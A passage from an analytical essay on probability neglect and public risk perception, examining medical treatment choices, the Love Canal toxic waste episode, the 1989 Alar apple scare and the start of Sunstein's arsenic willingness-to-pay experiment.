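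None of these studies compared real patients with real physicians on matched choices about drugs and money. Popovic and colleagues gave matched choices only to students, and Ubel and colleagues studied physicians but had no money condition, so it is unknown whether the gap between drugs and money is smaller among physicians. An experiment could separate the three explanations much better if it gave physicians both kinds of choice, randomly assigned them to choose for themselves or for a patient, and measured their feelings and their fear of blame.

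### Tables, icon arrays and other remedies

Everyone in the surveys by Amsterlaw and colleagues saw a table comparing the two operations, and about half still chose the one with more deaths. The researchers then changed the presentation in several ways.

| Presentation | Chose operation B |
|---|---|
| Original table of percentages | 51% |
| Some complications added to operation B | 51% |
| Four complications combined in one row | 40% |
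| Results per 1,000 patients, deaths divided by cause | 40% |
| Results per 1,000 patients, complications shown as part of the cured group | 39% |
| Each complication first compared with death | 49% |

No version differed significantly from the original, but the surveys were too small to detect moderate effects. For the version in which 39% chose operation B, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 27-point fall to a 3-point rise. All three versions with results around 40% combined the complications into a single category. Across these three, about 39% of people chose operation B, compared with about 49% across all the versions that listed the complications separately. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, so combining complications may help somewhat. However, the researchers recruited people for the different versions in different places, including a bus station and a library,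 and a comparison made after seeing the results needs a new test.

The surveys provide little evidence about whether a common denominator helps. Percentages already share a denominator of 100, and the versions that used numbers per 1,000 patients also combined the complications. Combining them could explain the whole improvement.

Popovic and colleagues recommend icon arrays (grids of coloured figures) because earlier research found that they help people understand risk. But understanding was rarely the problem with the colon cancer choice. In the first survey, only two people mistakenly wrote that operation B offered the better chance of survival. The colorectal cancer study gave everyone visual aids, so we can't tell whether the aids changed anyone's choice. An icon array might make four extra deaths harder to dismiss, but it might also draw attention to the four people with complications.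 None of these experiments compared an icon array with plain numbers for choices about vivid side effects.

Letting people sample the outcomes had mixed effects in the second Konstanz study. Students who sampled were more consistent, reversing 40% of their choices between drugs and money, compared with 47% for those who read the probabilities. But only 49% of the samplers followed expected value across both kinds of choice, compared with 61% of the readers.

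Changing the question may do more than changing how risks are displayed. In *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* (2025), people relied more on a treatment's effectiveness when they supplied a number that made two treatments equally ethical, and more on patients' suffering when they chose between treatments or rated them. A doctor could similarly ask a patient how low operation B's death rate would have to be for it to seem as good as operation A. Someone who prefers every complication to death should name a figure below 20%, which might make her notice the contradiction. The experiment concerned moral judgments, so it remains to be tested whether this question would change patients' own decisions.

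In an interview with Patient Care Online, Ubel also suggested that clinicians encourage patients to imagine themselves in other people's position. If patients respond as the physicians did, this might shift their choices by roughly 13 or 14 percentage points. It would help people who choose operation B despite preferring a colostomy to death. But it could lead someone who would truly rather die than be paralysed to accept a flu treatment she doesn't want.

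## Love Canal and the argument that public fear produces excessive law

Sunstein proposed probability neglect to explain laws as well as private choices. While a patient who ignores the odds mostly harms herself, a government may spend billions of dollars on a danger when millions of voters ignore its odds. His first example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where chemicals from an old dump seeped into people's homes.

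### The dump and the two emergencies

Love Canal was a trench that William T. Love began in 1894 for a hydroelectric scheme and never finished. *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2009) reports that the Hooker Chemical Company dumped about 21,800 tons of at least 200 chemicals in it between 1942 and 1953. Hooker then sold the land to the school board for $1, with a disclaimer in the deed about harm from the waste. The board built a primary school beside the dump, and by 1972 houses bordered the dump.

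Heavy rain in 1976 and 1977 raised the water table and brought some of the waste to the surface. Early in 1978, officials began finding toxic vapours in basements. According to the local newspaper's chronology in the University at Buffalo Libraries' *Love Canal Chronologies*, on 2 August 1978 the state health commissioner, Robert Whalen, declared an emergency, closed the school and ordered the evacuation of pregnant women and children under two. Five days later, President Jimmy Carter approved federal aid, and the state eventually moved 236 families at a cost of $10 million.

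According to Retro Report's *Toxic Waste in the Neighborhood*, officials told about 700 other families, who lived farther from the dump, that they were not in imminent danger. A fence now separated these families from the empty houses. Lois Gibbs, a housewife who led the homeowners' association, campaigned for the state to move them too. In November 1979, a federal report put residents' odds of getting cancer as high as 1 in 10.

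On 17 May 1980, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced that 11 of 36 residents tested had chromosome damage. Two days later, angry residents held two EPA officials for about six hours. On 21 May, Carter declared a second emergency so that the remaining families could leave temporarily. In its announcement, EPA (1980) conceded that the health studies were preliminary but argued that "prudence" required moving people while researchers did better studies.

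In October, Carter agreed to give the state a $7.5 million grant and a $7.5 million loan to buy the homes of families who wanted to leave for good. Congress passed the Superfund law the same year, setting aside $1.6 billion over five years to clean up hazardous waste sites across the country. Love Canal stayed on the law's priority list until 2004, when EPA declared the cleanup complete, according to Insurance Journal's *EPA Removes N.Y.'s Love Canal from Superfund List* (2004).

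By then, scientists had been arguing about the health studies for more than two decades. Time's *Another look at Love Canal* describes a review of the evidence by a panel of doctors, which New York's governor requested in 1980. The panel found no scientific evidence of acute health effects and no conclusive evidence of long-term damage. It criticised the chromosome study for having no control group, and a later study that had a control group found no excess of abnormalities. The panel concluded that nobody had shown the neighbourhood to be harmful, but it did not conclude that the neighbourhood was safe.

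### What happened to the residents' health

The state health department interviewed 6,181 current and former residents between 1978 and 1982, and began tracing them in 1996. This follow-up produced the cancer study and *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008). The table compares the residents with people of the same age and sex in New York State outside New York City, for the years up to 1996.

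| Outcome | Residents' rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 5% lower | 17% lower to 5% higher |
| Bladder cancer | 44% higher | 9% lower to 116% higher |
| Kidney cancer | 48% higher | 24% lower to 158% higher |
| All deaths | 4% higher | 4% lower to 12% higher |
| Deaths from heart attack | 39% higher | 16% to 66% higher |
| Deaths from injury | 41% higher | 8% to 81% higher |

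Doctors diagnosed 304 cancers among the 5,052 people in the cancer study, compared with about 320 expected. The top of the confidence interval allows for about 16 extra cases. An added risk of 1 in 10 for everyone would eventually have caused about 500 extra cases. Most of those might have come later, since cancer can take decades to appear and the typical resident was 30 when the study began, but a follow-up averaging 15 years would probably have found more than 16 of them.

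The excess of heart attacks disappeared when Gensburg and colleagues compared residents with the rest of Niagara County, so it probably had more to do with the region than with the dump. The excess of deaths from injury, including suicides and car accidents, remained, with 62 deaths, about 18 more than expected. They could not rule out effects of the chemicals or of psychological stress, but they compared many causes of death, and a few were likely to look high by chance.

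The evidence of harm is better for pregnancies. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* (Austin et al., 2011) found that children born there before the evacuations were significantly more likely to be premature than children born in the rest of the state. Birth defects may also have been more common. Preliminary figures in the Sun Journal (2004) put the rate at 3% for babies born to former residents from 1983 to 1996, compared with 2% elsewhere upstate. Austin and colleagues report an excess among boys, but the confidence interval included no increase. Stored blood samples from people who had lived closest to the dump had higher levels of two of its chemicals.

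None of this settles how dangerous the dump was. The researchers had to estimate exposure from where and when people had lived, and Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, points out that errors in such estimates can hide real effects. *The Final White Wash at Love Canal*, from Gibbs's Center for Health, Environment and Justice, accuses the state of deliberately failing to assess the damage, yet also cites the study's bladder and kidney cancer figures as proof of serious harm. The confidence intervals for those figures are too wide to support that claim. The residents had also moved away, so the studies can't show what would have happened if they had stayed.

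The contamination probably harmed some pregnancies without causing a large increase in cancer or death. That is much less harm than residents feared, but more than Kuran and Sunstein (1999) accepted in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*. Writing before these studies, they said it was unproven that the contamination, "assuming it occurred", had ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

### From vivid harm to costly law

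Sunstein argues that vivid harms make people insensitive to probability, so they demand protection even from unlikely harms. Officials, he says, respond with laws that cost far more than the risk justifies. He makes the same argument about airline security and about Alar, a chemical used on apples. He also says that he can't demonstrate it rigorously, because interest groups and mistaken beliefs affect legislation too.

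Evidence that residents were insensitive to probability would have to come from people who heard and believed that the risk was low, yet reacted as if it were high. Sunstein's evidence is that the local health department publicised studies finding little sign of illness, but this calmed no one because the numbers "had no meaning" to residents. One mother of three sick children looked at a sheet of figures and began to cry. But Kuran and Sunstein, in their account of the same episode, add that the department had not explained what the figures meant, so the mother can't have neglected a probability, because nobody had given her one.

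Most of what officials told residents was alarming. Whalen called the dump a "great and imminent peril" and published a report with "time bomb" in its title. Kuran and Sunstein write that EPA considered the toxicity not at all threatening in early 1978, but according to the newspaper chronology, the agency concluded in May of that year that the basement vapours were a serious health threat. Anyone who heard the later figure of 1 in 10 and wanted to leave was responding to the stated probability rather than neglecting it.

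In polls at the time, 80% of Americans wanted the federal government to find and clean up hazardous waste sites promptly. But the polls don't show that this demand was nearly as strong for sites with a tiny risk as for sites with a large one, which Sunstein's argument requires. Love Canal residents also had a financial reason to demand a buyout. As early as 1978, Time's *A Nightmare in Niagara* reported that their houses had become almost impossible to sell. A family with its savings in such a house would want the state to buy it even if the family thought the chance of illness was small.

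Love Canal supports the claim that officials respond to public demand much better than it supports the claim that public fear produces excessive law. New York's governor faced a close election in 1978, and Carter needed his support against Edward Kennedy in 1980. In his *Remarks on Signing the West Valley Demonstration Project Act* (1980), Carter told residents that without Gibbs's advocacy there might never have been an emergency declaration. The day after the declaration, members of Congress held a joint hearing and discussed its implications for the pending hazardous waste law (US House of Representatives, *Love Canal*, 1980).

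However, officials also influenced the public. When Whalen told only pregnant women and toddlers to leave, Gibbs demanded to know what the dump would do to everyone else. EPA used the announcement of the second emergency to call for the Superfund law, which it had begun drafting before Love Canal became national news. Carter's government had proposed a fund of $1.63 billion in June 1979, so the events of May 1980 may have helped to pass the law but can't explain the size of the fund. Officials sometimes refused requests, too. EPA's *Ruckelshaus Denies Request to Buy Love Canal Homes* (1984) reports that the agency's head declined to buy 25 rented houses and some other property there because he thought the money would do more for people's health at other sites.

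Whether the cost was out of proportion depends on the estimate of the risk. The first evacuation cost about $42,000 per family. At an illustrative value of $2 million per death prevented, moving a family would be worthwhile on health grounds if it removed at least about a 1 in 50 chance that one of them would die. An added cancer risk of 1 in 10 for each person would easily meet that test. The follow-up studies suggest that the true risk was far lower, but officials in 1978 could not have known that.

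Sunstein's case is stronger for the national programme. The EPA said in 1980 that Love Canal exposed more people to more chemicals at higher levels than any other abandoned site then known. If Congress and the public treated ordinary sites as though they were as dangerous as Love Canal, they may well have overspent. Congress had allotted the programme $13.6 billion by 1994, and Kuran and Sunstein argue that campaigns on diet and exercise could have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less.

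But overspending on a programme isn't necessarily a sign of probability neglect. Sunstein writes that the government still takes little account of the probability of harm when choosing which sites to clean up, and cites James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi's *Calculating Risks* (1999). Yet elsewhere in the essay, he says the book criticises EPA for a serious but nearly opposite fault, looking *only* at the probability of harm and ignoring how many people live near a site.

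### Outrage and a 4,000-fold difference in risk

Sunstein's argument relies on experiments because Love Canal offers so little evidence that fear made people insensitive to probability. His own experiment, on arsenic in drinking water, was inconclusive. He also cites two papers by Peter Sandman and colleagues. They compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which they expected to cause outrage, with reactions to radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses. When the risk was identical, people saw the nuclear waste as a much greater threat and were more inclined to act. Outrage made almost as much difference as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk.

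That figure could mean that outrage has a very large effect, or that people hardly responded to the size of the risk. Suppose people rate a threat out of 10, and the average rating rises by 0.3 points whenever the risk rises tenfold. A 4,000-fold increase is about 3.6 tenfold steps, so it adds about 1.1 points, and outrage would add the same amount. If each step added a full point, the same figure of 4,000 would mean that outrage added about 3.6 points.

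Sandman and colleagues then showed people how the risks compared with normal levels, which cut the effect of outrage to that of a nearly 2,000-fold increase. This is about half the earlier multiple, but it only reduces the number of tenfold steps from 3.6 to 3.3. If ratings rise evenly with each step, the comparisons removed only about 8% of the effect.

Neither figure measures probability neglect, because outrage could make a risk seem more threatening at every probability. A more relevant result from Sandman and colleagues is that people responded the same way to a 1 in 100,000 risk from nuclear waste as to a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. But in the insurance studies, responses to probabilities this small varied just as little when nothing was outrageous. The result therefore can't be attributed to outrage without knowing how people responded to the same two risks from radon, which Sunstein doesn't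 report.

### Rumour, distrust and uncertainty

Three years before he proposed probability neglect, Sunstein explained Love Canal differently. In a 1999 article, he and Timur Kuran argued that fear spread there through an availability cascade, in which people who hear others talk about a danger recall it more easily, find it more plausible, and repeat it. People join partly because they assume others know something, and partly because they don't want to seem callous. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who set off such cascades "availability entrepreneurs", and Gibbs is their main example. She went door to door, urged residents to report every symptom, even extra pimples, and planned to take coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news.

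A cascade can produce extreme beliefs from very little evidence. Suppose a resident initially thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the dump is making people ill, and reasonably doubles the odds whenever a neighbour independently concludes that it is. After ten neighbours, the odds have risen 1,024-fold and she thinks the chance is about 50%. If nine of them were only repeating the first, she should have doubled the odds once, to about 1 in 500. She has badly overcounted the independent opinions, but if she then moves out, she is acting on her estimate of the probability.

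An availability cascade fits Love Canal better than probability neglect does, because residents were saying that the dump was making their children sick, not that the odds didn't matter. But a cascade can't fully explain the case, since it began with actual chemicals in people's basements, and Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades sometimes draw attention to serious problems. Properly separating the two explanations would have required asking residents how likely they thought illness was and comparing their answers with what they were willing to do.

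Residents also had reasons to distrust reassurance. The state told families beyond the fence that they were safe, but in February 1979, after documenting problems with pregnancies, it offered to move those with pregnant women or small children. In April, there were reports that levels of dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, were 100 times higher than previously stated. The same month, a congressman revealed a 1958 Hooker memorandum about children burned by material at the site. Someone who then heard a low figure from an official could sensibly assume that the real one might be much higher. This fits Sandman and colleagues' finding that explanations from a distrusted source did little to calm people. They also found that a trusted, neutral source could reduce people's concern considerably by comparing the risk with familiar ones and telling them at what level to act.

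Even people who trusted the officials faced real uncertainty, and Sunstein accepts the minimax rule in such cases. In May 1980, officials could either move families for what EPA expected to be a few months or leave them there while researchers found out whether the dump was harming them. Moving them temporarily while waiting for better evidence was a fairly modest precaution. Buying their homes is harder to defend on these grounds, particularly after the doctors' panel had rejected the studies that prompted the second emergency.

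### Values and culture

People might also care about things that a count of deaths leaves out. The residents hadn't chosen to live on chemical waste, a company had put it there, and many of those at risk were children. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) reviews a book by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued that ordinary people have a "rival rationality" that takes such things into account. In the late 1980s, EPA asked the public and its own experts to rank environmental risks to health. Hazardous waste sites were among the public's five greatest concerns, but the experts did not consider them a high risk. The experts ranked radon and indoor air pollution high, but the public ranked them lowest.

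Sunstein attributes most of this disagreement to mistakes. He notes that people overestimate deaths from well-publicised causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate deaths from strokes and diabetes. Slovic also tested whether people believe that anyone exposed to a carcinogen is likely to get cancer. Someone who believes this would be terrified by a trace of benzene in her basement because she misjudged the probability of cancer, not because she ignored it.

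Values could also explain part of the disagreement. A person might reasonably pay more to prevent a death caused by a company's waste than one caused by radon from the ground. That preference justifies paying more at any given level of risk, but it doesn't justify paying the same amount when the risk changes.

Slovic returned to the argument with Dan Kahan, Donald Braman and John Gastil in *Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's later book, also called *Laws of Fear*. They argue that people judge dangers in ways that fit their idea of a good society, a tendency they call cultural cognition. People who resent inequality and value solidarity tend to suspect industry, so they readily believe its waste is dangerous. People who value markets or traditional authority tend to doubt the danger, because accepting it would invite restrictions on things they respect. In a national survey,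 these outlooks predicted beliefs about environmental risks better than education or income did. Experts have such outlooks too, so the reviewers object that giving experts more power, as Sunstein recommends, would favour some citizens' values and dismiss others' as errors.

Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural cognition is a form of flawed reasoning rather than an alternative to it, because people pick up beliefs from those around them and let their moral commitments distort their view of the facts. He thinks a democracy should respect its citizens' values but need not act on their factual mistakes. His argument is convincing for questions like whether the dump caused cancer, since values can't change the answer. It is less convincing when the experts have no answer, because someone must then use their values to decide how much evidence of danger is enough.

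Neither side's account explains Love Canal very well. Cultural outlooks change slowly, but concern about waste sites rose sharply between 1978 and 1980. Cultural outlooks should also divide people, yet four in five Americans wanted the sites cleaned up. Cultural cognition is mainly a theory about how people judge the size of a risk. If it is right, people who disagree about a danger may all be acting sensibly on their own estimates, and probability neglect would explain less of the public's fear than Sunstein thinks.

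### Courts, cost-benefit review and the harm of fear

Sunstein's main remedy is to make government agencies estimate probabilities before they act. His model is the Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had argued that it could restrict a chemical because it caused cancer, without working out how likely that was. The Court required OSHA to show a "significant" risk. It suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of cancer might well be significant, but 1 in a billion would not be.

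Those two figures differ by a factor of a million, which leaves agencies a lot of discretion. OSHA later treated a risk of 1.64 in 1,000 as significant and said 0.6 in 100,000 might be approaching a safe level. EPA's various programmes accept risks between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. A threshold for individual risk also doesn't account for how many people face the risk.

Cost-benefit analysis considers the number of people affected as well as the probability of harm. In 1991, a federal appeals court struck down EPA's ban on asbestos products, partly because of the agency's own figures. Banning asbestos shingles, for example, would have cost $23 million to $34 million and saved an expected 0.32 lives, or $72 million to $106 million per life. Sunstein wants a White House office to review regulations using cost-benefit analysis, and wants Congress to leave more decisions to specialists who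 are less exposed to public alarm. He and Kuran also proposed a public website with reliable information about risks.

Sunstein also defends the government's decision in 1986 to stop requiring agencies to describe the worst case in their environmental reports. In one dispute, over a development in Washington State, the worst case was the devastation of a herd of mule deer. He thinks it was rational for environmental groups to want such scenarios in the reports, because vivid ones attract support, and equally rational for the government to leave out the most speculative ones.

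These rules might have restrained Superfund's spending on minor sites, but they probably wouldn't have prevented the evacuations at Love Canal, where the estimated cancer risk of 1 in 10 was 100 times the level that the Court thought might be significant. That estimate was apparently much too high, and requiring agencies to quantify risks doesn't help when the numbers are wrong. Independent review before publication would have helped more, especially with the chromosome study.

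Sunstein counts even groundless fear as a real loss, so he concedes that a government may reasonably pay to reduce a tiny risk if informing people has not calmed them and the relief is worth the cost. Carter gave much the same justification for buying the homes at Love Canal. He admitted that the science was confused, but said that the worst of the suffering was perhaps the "mental anguish" and uncertainty. The federal money came to about $20,000 per family, half of it a loan. For people who were frightened and could not sell their houses, the relief may well have been worth that much, even if the chemicals were doing them little harm.

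This concession weakens Sunstein's remedy. If fear counts as a cost and barely changes with probability, a cost-benefit analysis that includes it will also favour spending on very unlikely harms. Sunstein suggests using the strength of public concern as a rough measure of fear until someone finds a better one. But availability entrepreneurs try to increase that concern, so the policy would reward them for frightening people. He considers whether people might become more fearful to get government help, and reasonably finds it unlikely, but he doesn't consider whether campaigners would have more reason to frighten them. Regulation may also convince people that there is something to fear, as he says of labels on genetically modified food and as Whalen discovered when he evacuated only the youngest children.

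## The pesticide Alar on apples

In 1989, parents worried about Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apple trees. They had several estimates of the risk, whereas Love Canal residents had few reliable ones, but the highest estimate for Alar was more than a thousand times the lowest. Alar is an awkward example for Sunstein because the EPA already considered the risk unacceptable before the public became alarmed.

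### From the orchard to *60 Minutes*

Alar was a trade name for daminozide, a growth regulator that US law treats as a pesticide. It kept apples on the tree longer, made them redder and helped them last in storage. Shoppers could not wash it off or peel it away. The main worry was UDMH, which forms when daminozide breaks down. This happens when manufacturers heat apples to make juice or sauce, and to a small extent in the body.

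EPA's *Preliminary Determination To Cancel Certain Daminozide Product Registrations* (1989) describes the agency's special review of Alar, which began in 1984. EPA drafted a ban in 1985, but its scientific advisers thought the animal studies were too weak to support a numerical estimate of the risk. The agency dropped the ban, lowered the permitted amounts and ordered the manufacturer, Uniroyal, to run new studies. On 1 February 1989, after seeing early results from mice, EPA announced that it would seek a ban, but it let Uniroyal keep selling Alar for another 18 months.

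On 26 February 1989, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported on a study by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group. According to HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, a post by a contributor who sides with NRDC, about 40 million people watched, and the images included a skull and crossbones. NRDC released the study, *Intolerable Risk* (1989), the next day. It covered 23 farm chemicals. Schools took apples off their menus, and apple sales plunged.

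Uniroyal stopped selling Alar for use on food in June and offered to buy back stocks. In November, according to EPA's *Daminozide (Alar) Pesticide Canceled for Food Uses* (1989), the agency announced that it would approve the company's request to cancel those uses. The alarm therefore seems to have ended sales about a year earlier than the February plan would have.

### Six estimates of the risk

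The table gives the main estimates in the same units. The first comes from the Los Angeles Times' *It's About Apples, and Growers' Attempt to Make Them Redder*. California's estimate and the estimate for children who consume a lot of apple juice and sauce come from the same newspaper's *Preschoolers Face 'Intolerable Risk' From Pesticides, Group Says* (1989).

| Estimate | Exposure | Added cancers per million people |
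|---|---|---|
| EPA, before the broadcast | Average diet, lifetime | Up to about 100 |
| EPA, 1 February 1989 | Average diet, lifetime | 45 |
| NRDC, 27 February 1989 | Average preschooler, before age six | About 250 |
| NRDC, same study | Preschoolers who have a lot of apple juice and sauce | About 910 |
| California, February 1989 | Not stated | Under 0.2 |
| EPA, 24 May 1989 | Average diet, lifetime | 41 to 49 |

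The top of EPA's range for May includes UDMH that forms in the body.

NRDC's risk estimate was about 18 times EPA's when both cover the first six years of life. EPA's May figures put the risk from a year of exposure at 5.2 in a million for an infant who was not breastfed and 1.7 in a million for a child aged one to six. One year at the first rate and five at the second come to about 14 in a million, compared with NRDC's 250. HuffPost concludes that the two estimates were only about five times apart, but it divides NRDC's 250 by EPA's 45, which covers a lifetime of exposure.

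Differences in diet explain little of that difference. NRDC used a 1985 government food survey and EPA used a larger one from 1977–78, and preschoolers' daily fruit consumption rose by 30% in between. Accounting for that rise still leaves a 14-fold gap. Much of it probably came from the toxicity data, since EPA complained that NRDC had relied on data that scientific reviewers had rejected. But EPA was not entirely consistent. *The True Story of Alar, Part 2* reports that EPA's cancer specialists had estimated the potency of UDMH in January 1987, although the advisers had said the data would not support an estimate.

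EPA's new figure also rested on thin evidence. EPA calculated a lifetime risk of 41 in a million by multiplying the average daily dose, 0.000047 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, by a potency of 0.88. The potency came from mice that had drunk UDMH for a year. Among males on the highest dose, 11 of 53 had blood vessel tumours, compared with none of the 45 that drank plain water. EPA then used a model to estimate the effect of far smaller doses on people. Lung tumours in the same mice implied a potency of 2.9, which would have more than tripled the risk, but EPA left them out because this strain often gets lung tumours anyway. The American Council on Science and Health (ACSH), an advocacy group, objects by contrast that 80% of the male mice died early because the dose itself was poisonous.

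EPA and NRDC also disagreed about children. EPA spread the lifetime risk evenly over 70 years, so a given dose per kilogram counted the same at age two as at 50. NRDC argued that young children are especially susceptible. *Pesticides in the Diets of Infants and Children* (National Research Council, 1993) later gave this argument some support, noting that early exposure may pose a greater cancer risk and that methods designed for adults may need changing.

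A child's cancer risk from six years of exposure was about 1 in 4,000 by NRDC's figures and at most 1 in 70,000 by EPA's. NRDC expected 4,700 to 6,000 eventual cancers among the country's 22 million preschoolers, while EPA's rates imply at most about 300. EPA's lifetime estimate works out to 175 cancers a year in a population of 250 million, but this was an upper bound and the true number could have been far smaller.

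### Frightened parents or slow regulators

Sunstein thinks that images of poisoned children led people to disregard how unlikely the harm was. Several facts fit this interpretation. The EPA said that the short-term risk was not significant. A toxicologist quoted in University of Washington Magazine's *Risky business* said that juice from treated apples was about as dangerous as chlorinated tap water. Even NRDC did not tell parents to give up apples. One of its scientists said that avoiding a single food would not protect children, because so many others carried residues.

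In *How 'Bout Them Apples?*, the Environmental Working Group, which campaigns on pesticides, takes the opposite view. Parents could not ban Alar, but they could stop buying apples while the government delayed. The EPA had already judged that Alar's risk outweighed its benefits, many of which were cosmetic. The agency expected a ban to raise the price of fresh apples by about 3% and called the effect on growers and consumers "insignificant to minor".

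EPA's reassurance and its ban were consistent. Another 18 months of exposure would have added at most 2.6 in a million to an average young child's cancer risk, too little to be an emergency, while a lifetime of exposure would have added far more. Whether the ban was worth its cost is less clear than either side suggests. EPA put the net cost to society of ending Alar's use on apples at $18 million to $81 million a year. Apples and apple products accounted for about 14 in a million of the lifetime risk, or roughly 50 cancers a year in a population of 250 million. The ban would therefore cost $0.4 million to $1.6 million per cancer avoided, less than the illustrative $2 million per death used for Love Canal. If the true risk was a tenth of this upper-bound estimate, the cost per cancer would be ten times as high and would exceed $2 million.

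A parent can decide what to buy without settling any of this. Suppose she would pay $5 to spare her three-year-old a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, and that replacing apples and apple juice for a year would cost her $20, including the value she puts on the inconvenience. For simplicity, assume that all the Alar in the child's diet comes from apples.

| What she believes | Risk per year, in a million | Worth of avoiding it | Decision |
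|---|---|---|---|
| EPA is right | 1.7 | $8.50 | Keep buying |
| NRDC is right | 42 | $210 | Stop |
| 10% chance that NRDC is right | 5.7 | $29 | Stop |

In the last row, she mostly believes the EPA and uses the probabilities as textbooks recommend, but she still stops buying apples. If her child likes pears just as much and they cost the same, she should switch even when she is certain the EPA is right. This also answers the comparison with tap water, because tap water is harder to replace than apple juice.

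A parent had reason to give NRDC at least a 10% chance of being right. Los Angeles Times' *Agency Admits Underestimating Exposure to Cancer-Causing Chemical* reports that EPA had said growers treated only about 4% of the apple crop, then raised its estimate to as much as 15%. Consumers Union, which tests products for the public, found Alar in 55% of the raw apples it sampled. EPA's correction made little difference to its estimate of the risk from apples, because the agency had measured residues in food from shops instead of calculating them from the share of the crop sprayed. But a parent could easily conclude that EPA might also be wrong about the risk, since it had been wrong about how much of the crop was treated.

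### What apple sales reveal

A fall in apple sales doesn't show whether buyers neglected the probability of harm or raised their estimate of it. A parent who has stopped buying apples can't buy any fewer, so she behaves the same way whether she thinks the risk is 6 in a million or 600 in a million. As at Love Canal, researchers would need people's own estimates of the risk to tell the two explanations apart.

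Van Ravenswaay and Hoehn (1991), in *Consumer Perspectives on Food Safety Issues*, report that shoppers in the New York and Newark area would have paid over 30% more for fresh apples without Alar in 1989, or about $2.35 a year for the average person in 1983 dollars. New York newspapers had put the risk as high as 0.58 cancers per million people a year. The study has no estimates of the risk shoppers perceived, but if they believed that figure, they were willing to pay about $4 to avoid a one-in-a-million annual risk. A review of studies on seat belts, smoke detectors and dangerous jobs had found values from $1.44 to $7.65, so van Ravenswaay and Hoehn suggest that people reacted to Alar much as they do to other risks.

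This is decent evidence that shoppers did not wildly overreact, but its strength depends on which risk they had in mind. The newspapers' figure matches EPA's estimate for all foods, including milk and juice. By EPA's numbers, fresh apples accounted for about 7% of that total, even counting the UDMH that forms in the body. A shopper who knew this would have been paying nearly $50 to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. Few shoppers are likely to have known it, and those who thought the whole risk came from fresh apples were simply misinformed.

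The timing of the lost sales is a problem for Sunstein's reading, because a dry announcement from a government agency apparently caused most of them. Akgungor (1992), in *The Economics of Consumer Response to Health-Risk Information in Food*, extended the New York study to July 1991. She found that demand fell as soon as EPA announced its concerns in July 1984, almost five years before the broadcast, and recovered fully when Uniroyal withdrew Alar. In the original study, that first drop accounted for 70% of the sales that New York retailers lost by July 1989.

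However, the losses from the 1984 announcement accumulated over five years. If most of the other 30% came in the five months from February 1989, monthly losses from the new publicity were about five times as large. The broadcast may well have had a strong effect, but it presented new and much higher estimates of the risk along with the skull and crossbones, and sales figures can't separate their effects.

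Growers' losses weakly suggest that shoppers paid some attention to the odds. Akgungor describes a study by Desmond O'Rourke that estimated the Washington State apple industry's loss at $130 million for the 1988–89 season. Of the three varieties O'Rourke examined, which included the green Granny Smith, Red Delicious was affected most. Growers used Alar almost exclusively on red apples, so this is roughly what one would expect if shoppers were avoiding the apples most likely to contain it.

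### What shoppers believed

In September 1990, van Ravenswaay and Hoehn mailed a survey to households across the country and got 906 replies. They asked how likely it was that pesticide residues in food would someday cause a health problem in the household. About 24% of respondents thought the chance was 1 in a million or less, and 26% thought it was 1 in 100 or more. They also used photographs of apples to find out how much extra people would pay for fruit with various labels.

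| Label | Extra price per pound |
|---|---|
| No pesticide residues above federal limits | 23.6 cents |
| No detectable pesticide residues | 23.6 cents |
| No pesticide residues | 37.5 cents |

People who thought the risks were large would pay less than a penny more for the labels than people who thought there were none. This is the closest the evidence on Alar comes to showing probability neglect, because beliefs about the risk varied by a factor of at least 10,000 while the amount people would pay hardly changed.

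Fear may not be the reason the prices were flat, though. The question covered any health problem, and people named allergies as well as cancer among the most likely, so someone who answered "1 in 100" may have been thinking of a rash. Many people also find it hard to put a number on a small risk, and careless answers would hide a real link between belief and price. The survey also didn't ask about a less frightening risk, for which prices might have been just as flat.

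An earlier study did find that people who saw a greater risk would pay more to avoid it, though the increase was much less than proportional. In 1985, James Hammitt questioned 45 people who bought organic or conventional food. The typical organic buyer's estimate of the risk of dying from conventional produce was about a thousand times the typical conventional buyer's, and the premium they would pay for safer produce was about ten times as large. The groups were small and probably differed in other ways, such as income and how they felt about farming.

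Van Ravenswaay and Hoehn suspect that uncertainty matters more than the average risk people have in mind. Their survey partly supports this, because people would pay almost 24 cents a pound for a label stating only that apples met existing legal limits. Those shoppers seem to have wanted proof that somebody had checked. If so, telling them that the average risk was tiny would have done little to reassure them, even if they understood the number.

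## Arsenic in drinking water

Nobody knows how the shoppers who gave up apples would have reacted to a smaller or less frightening risk. Sunstein varied both the size of a risk and how frightening it was in an experiment on arsenic, a poison that seeps into drinking water from rocks and soil and causes cancer. He ran the experiment soon after a political fight over how much arsenic American tap water may contain. Sunstein and Zeckhauser later presented that fight as another case of a government responding to public fear.

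### Eighty-three law students

Sunstein asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago for the most they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Each student read one of four versions of the question, with a risk of either 1 in 1,000,000 or 1 in 100,000. At each risk level, one version simply mentioned cancer, while the other called it "very gruesome and intensely painful" and described it eating away at the internal organs. Students ticked one of seven amounts: $0, $25, $50, $100, $200, $400, or $800 or more.

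| | Plain description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| Mean at 1 in 1,000,000 | $71.25 | $132.95 |
| Mean at 1 in 100,000 | $194.44 | $241.30 |
| Rise in dollars | $123 | $108 |
| Rise in per cent | 173% | 81% |
| Median at 1 in 1,000,000 | $25 | $100 |
| Median at 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |

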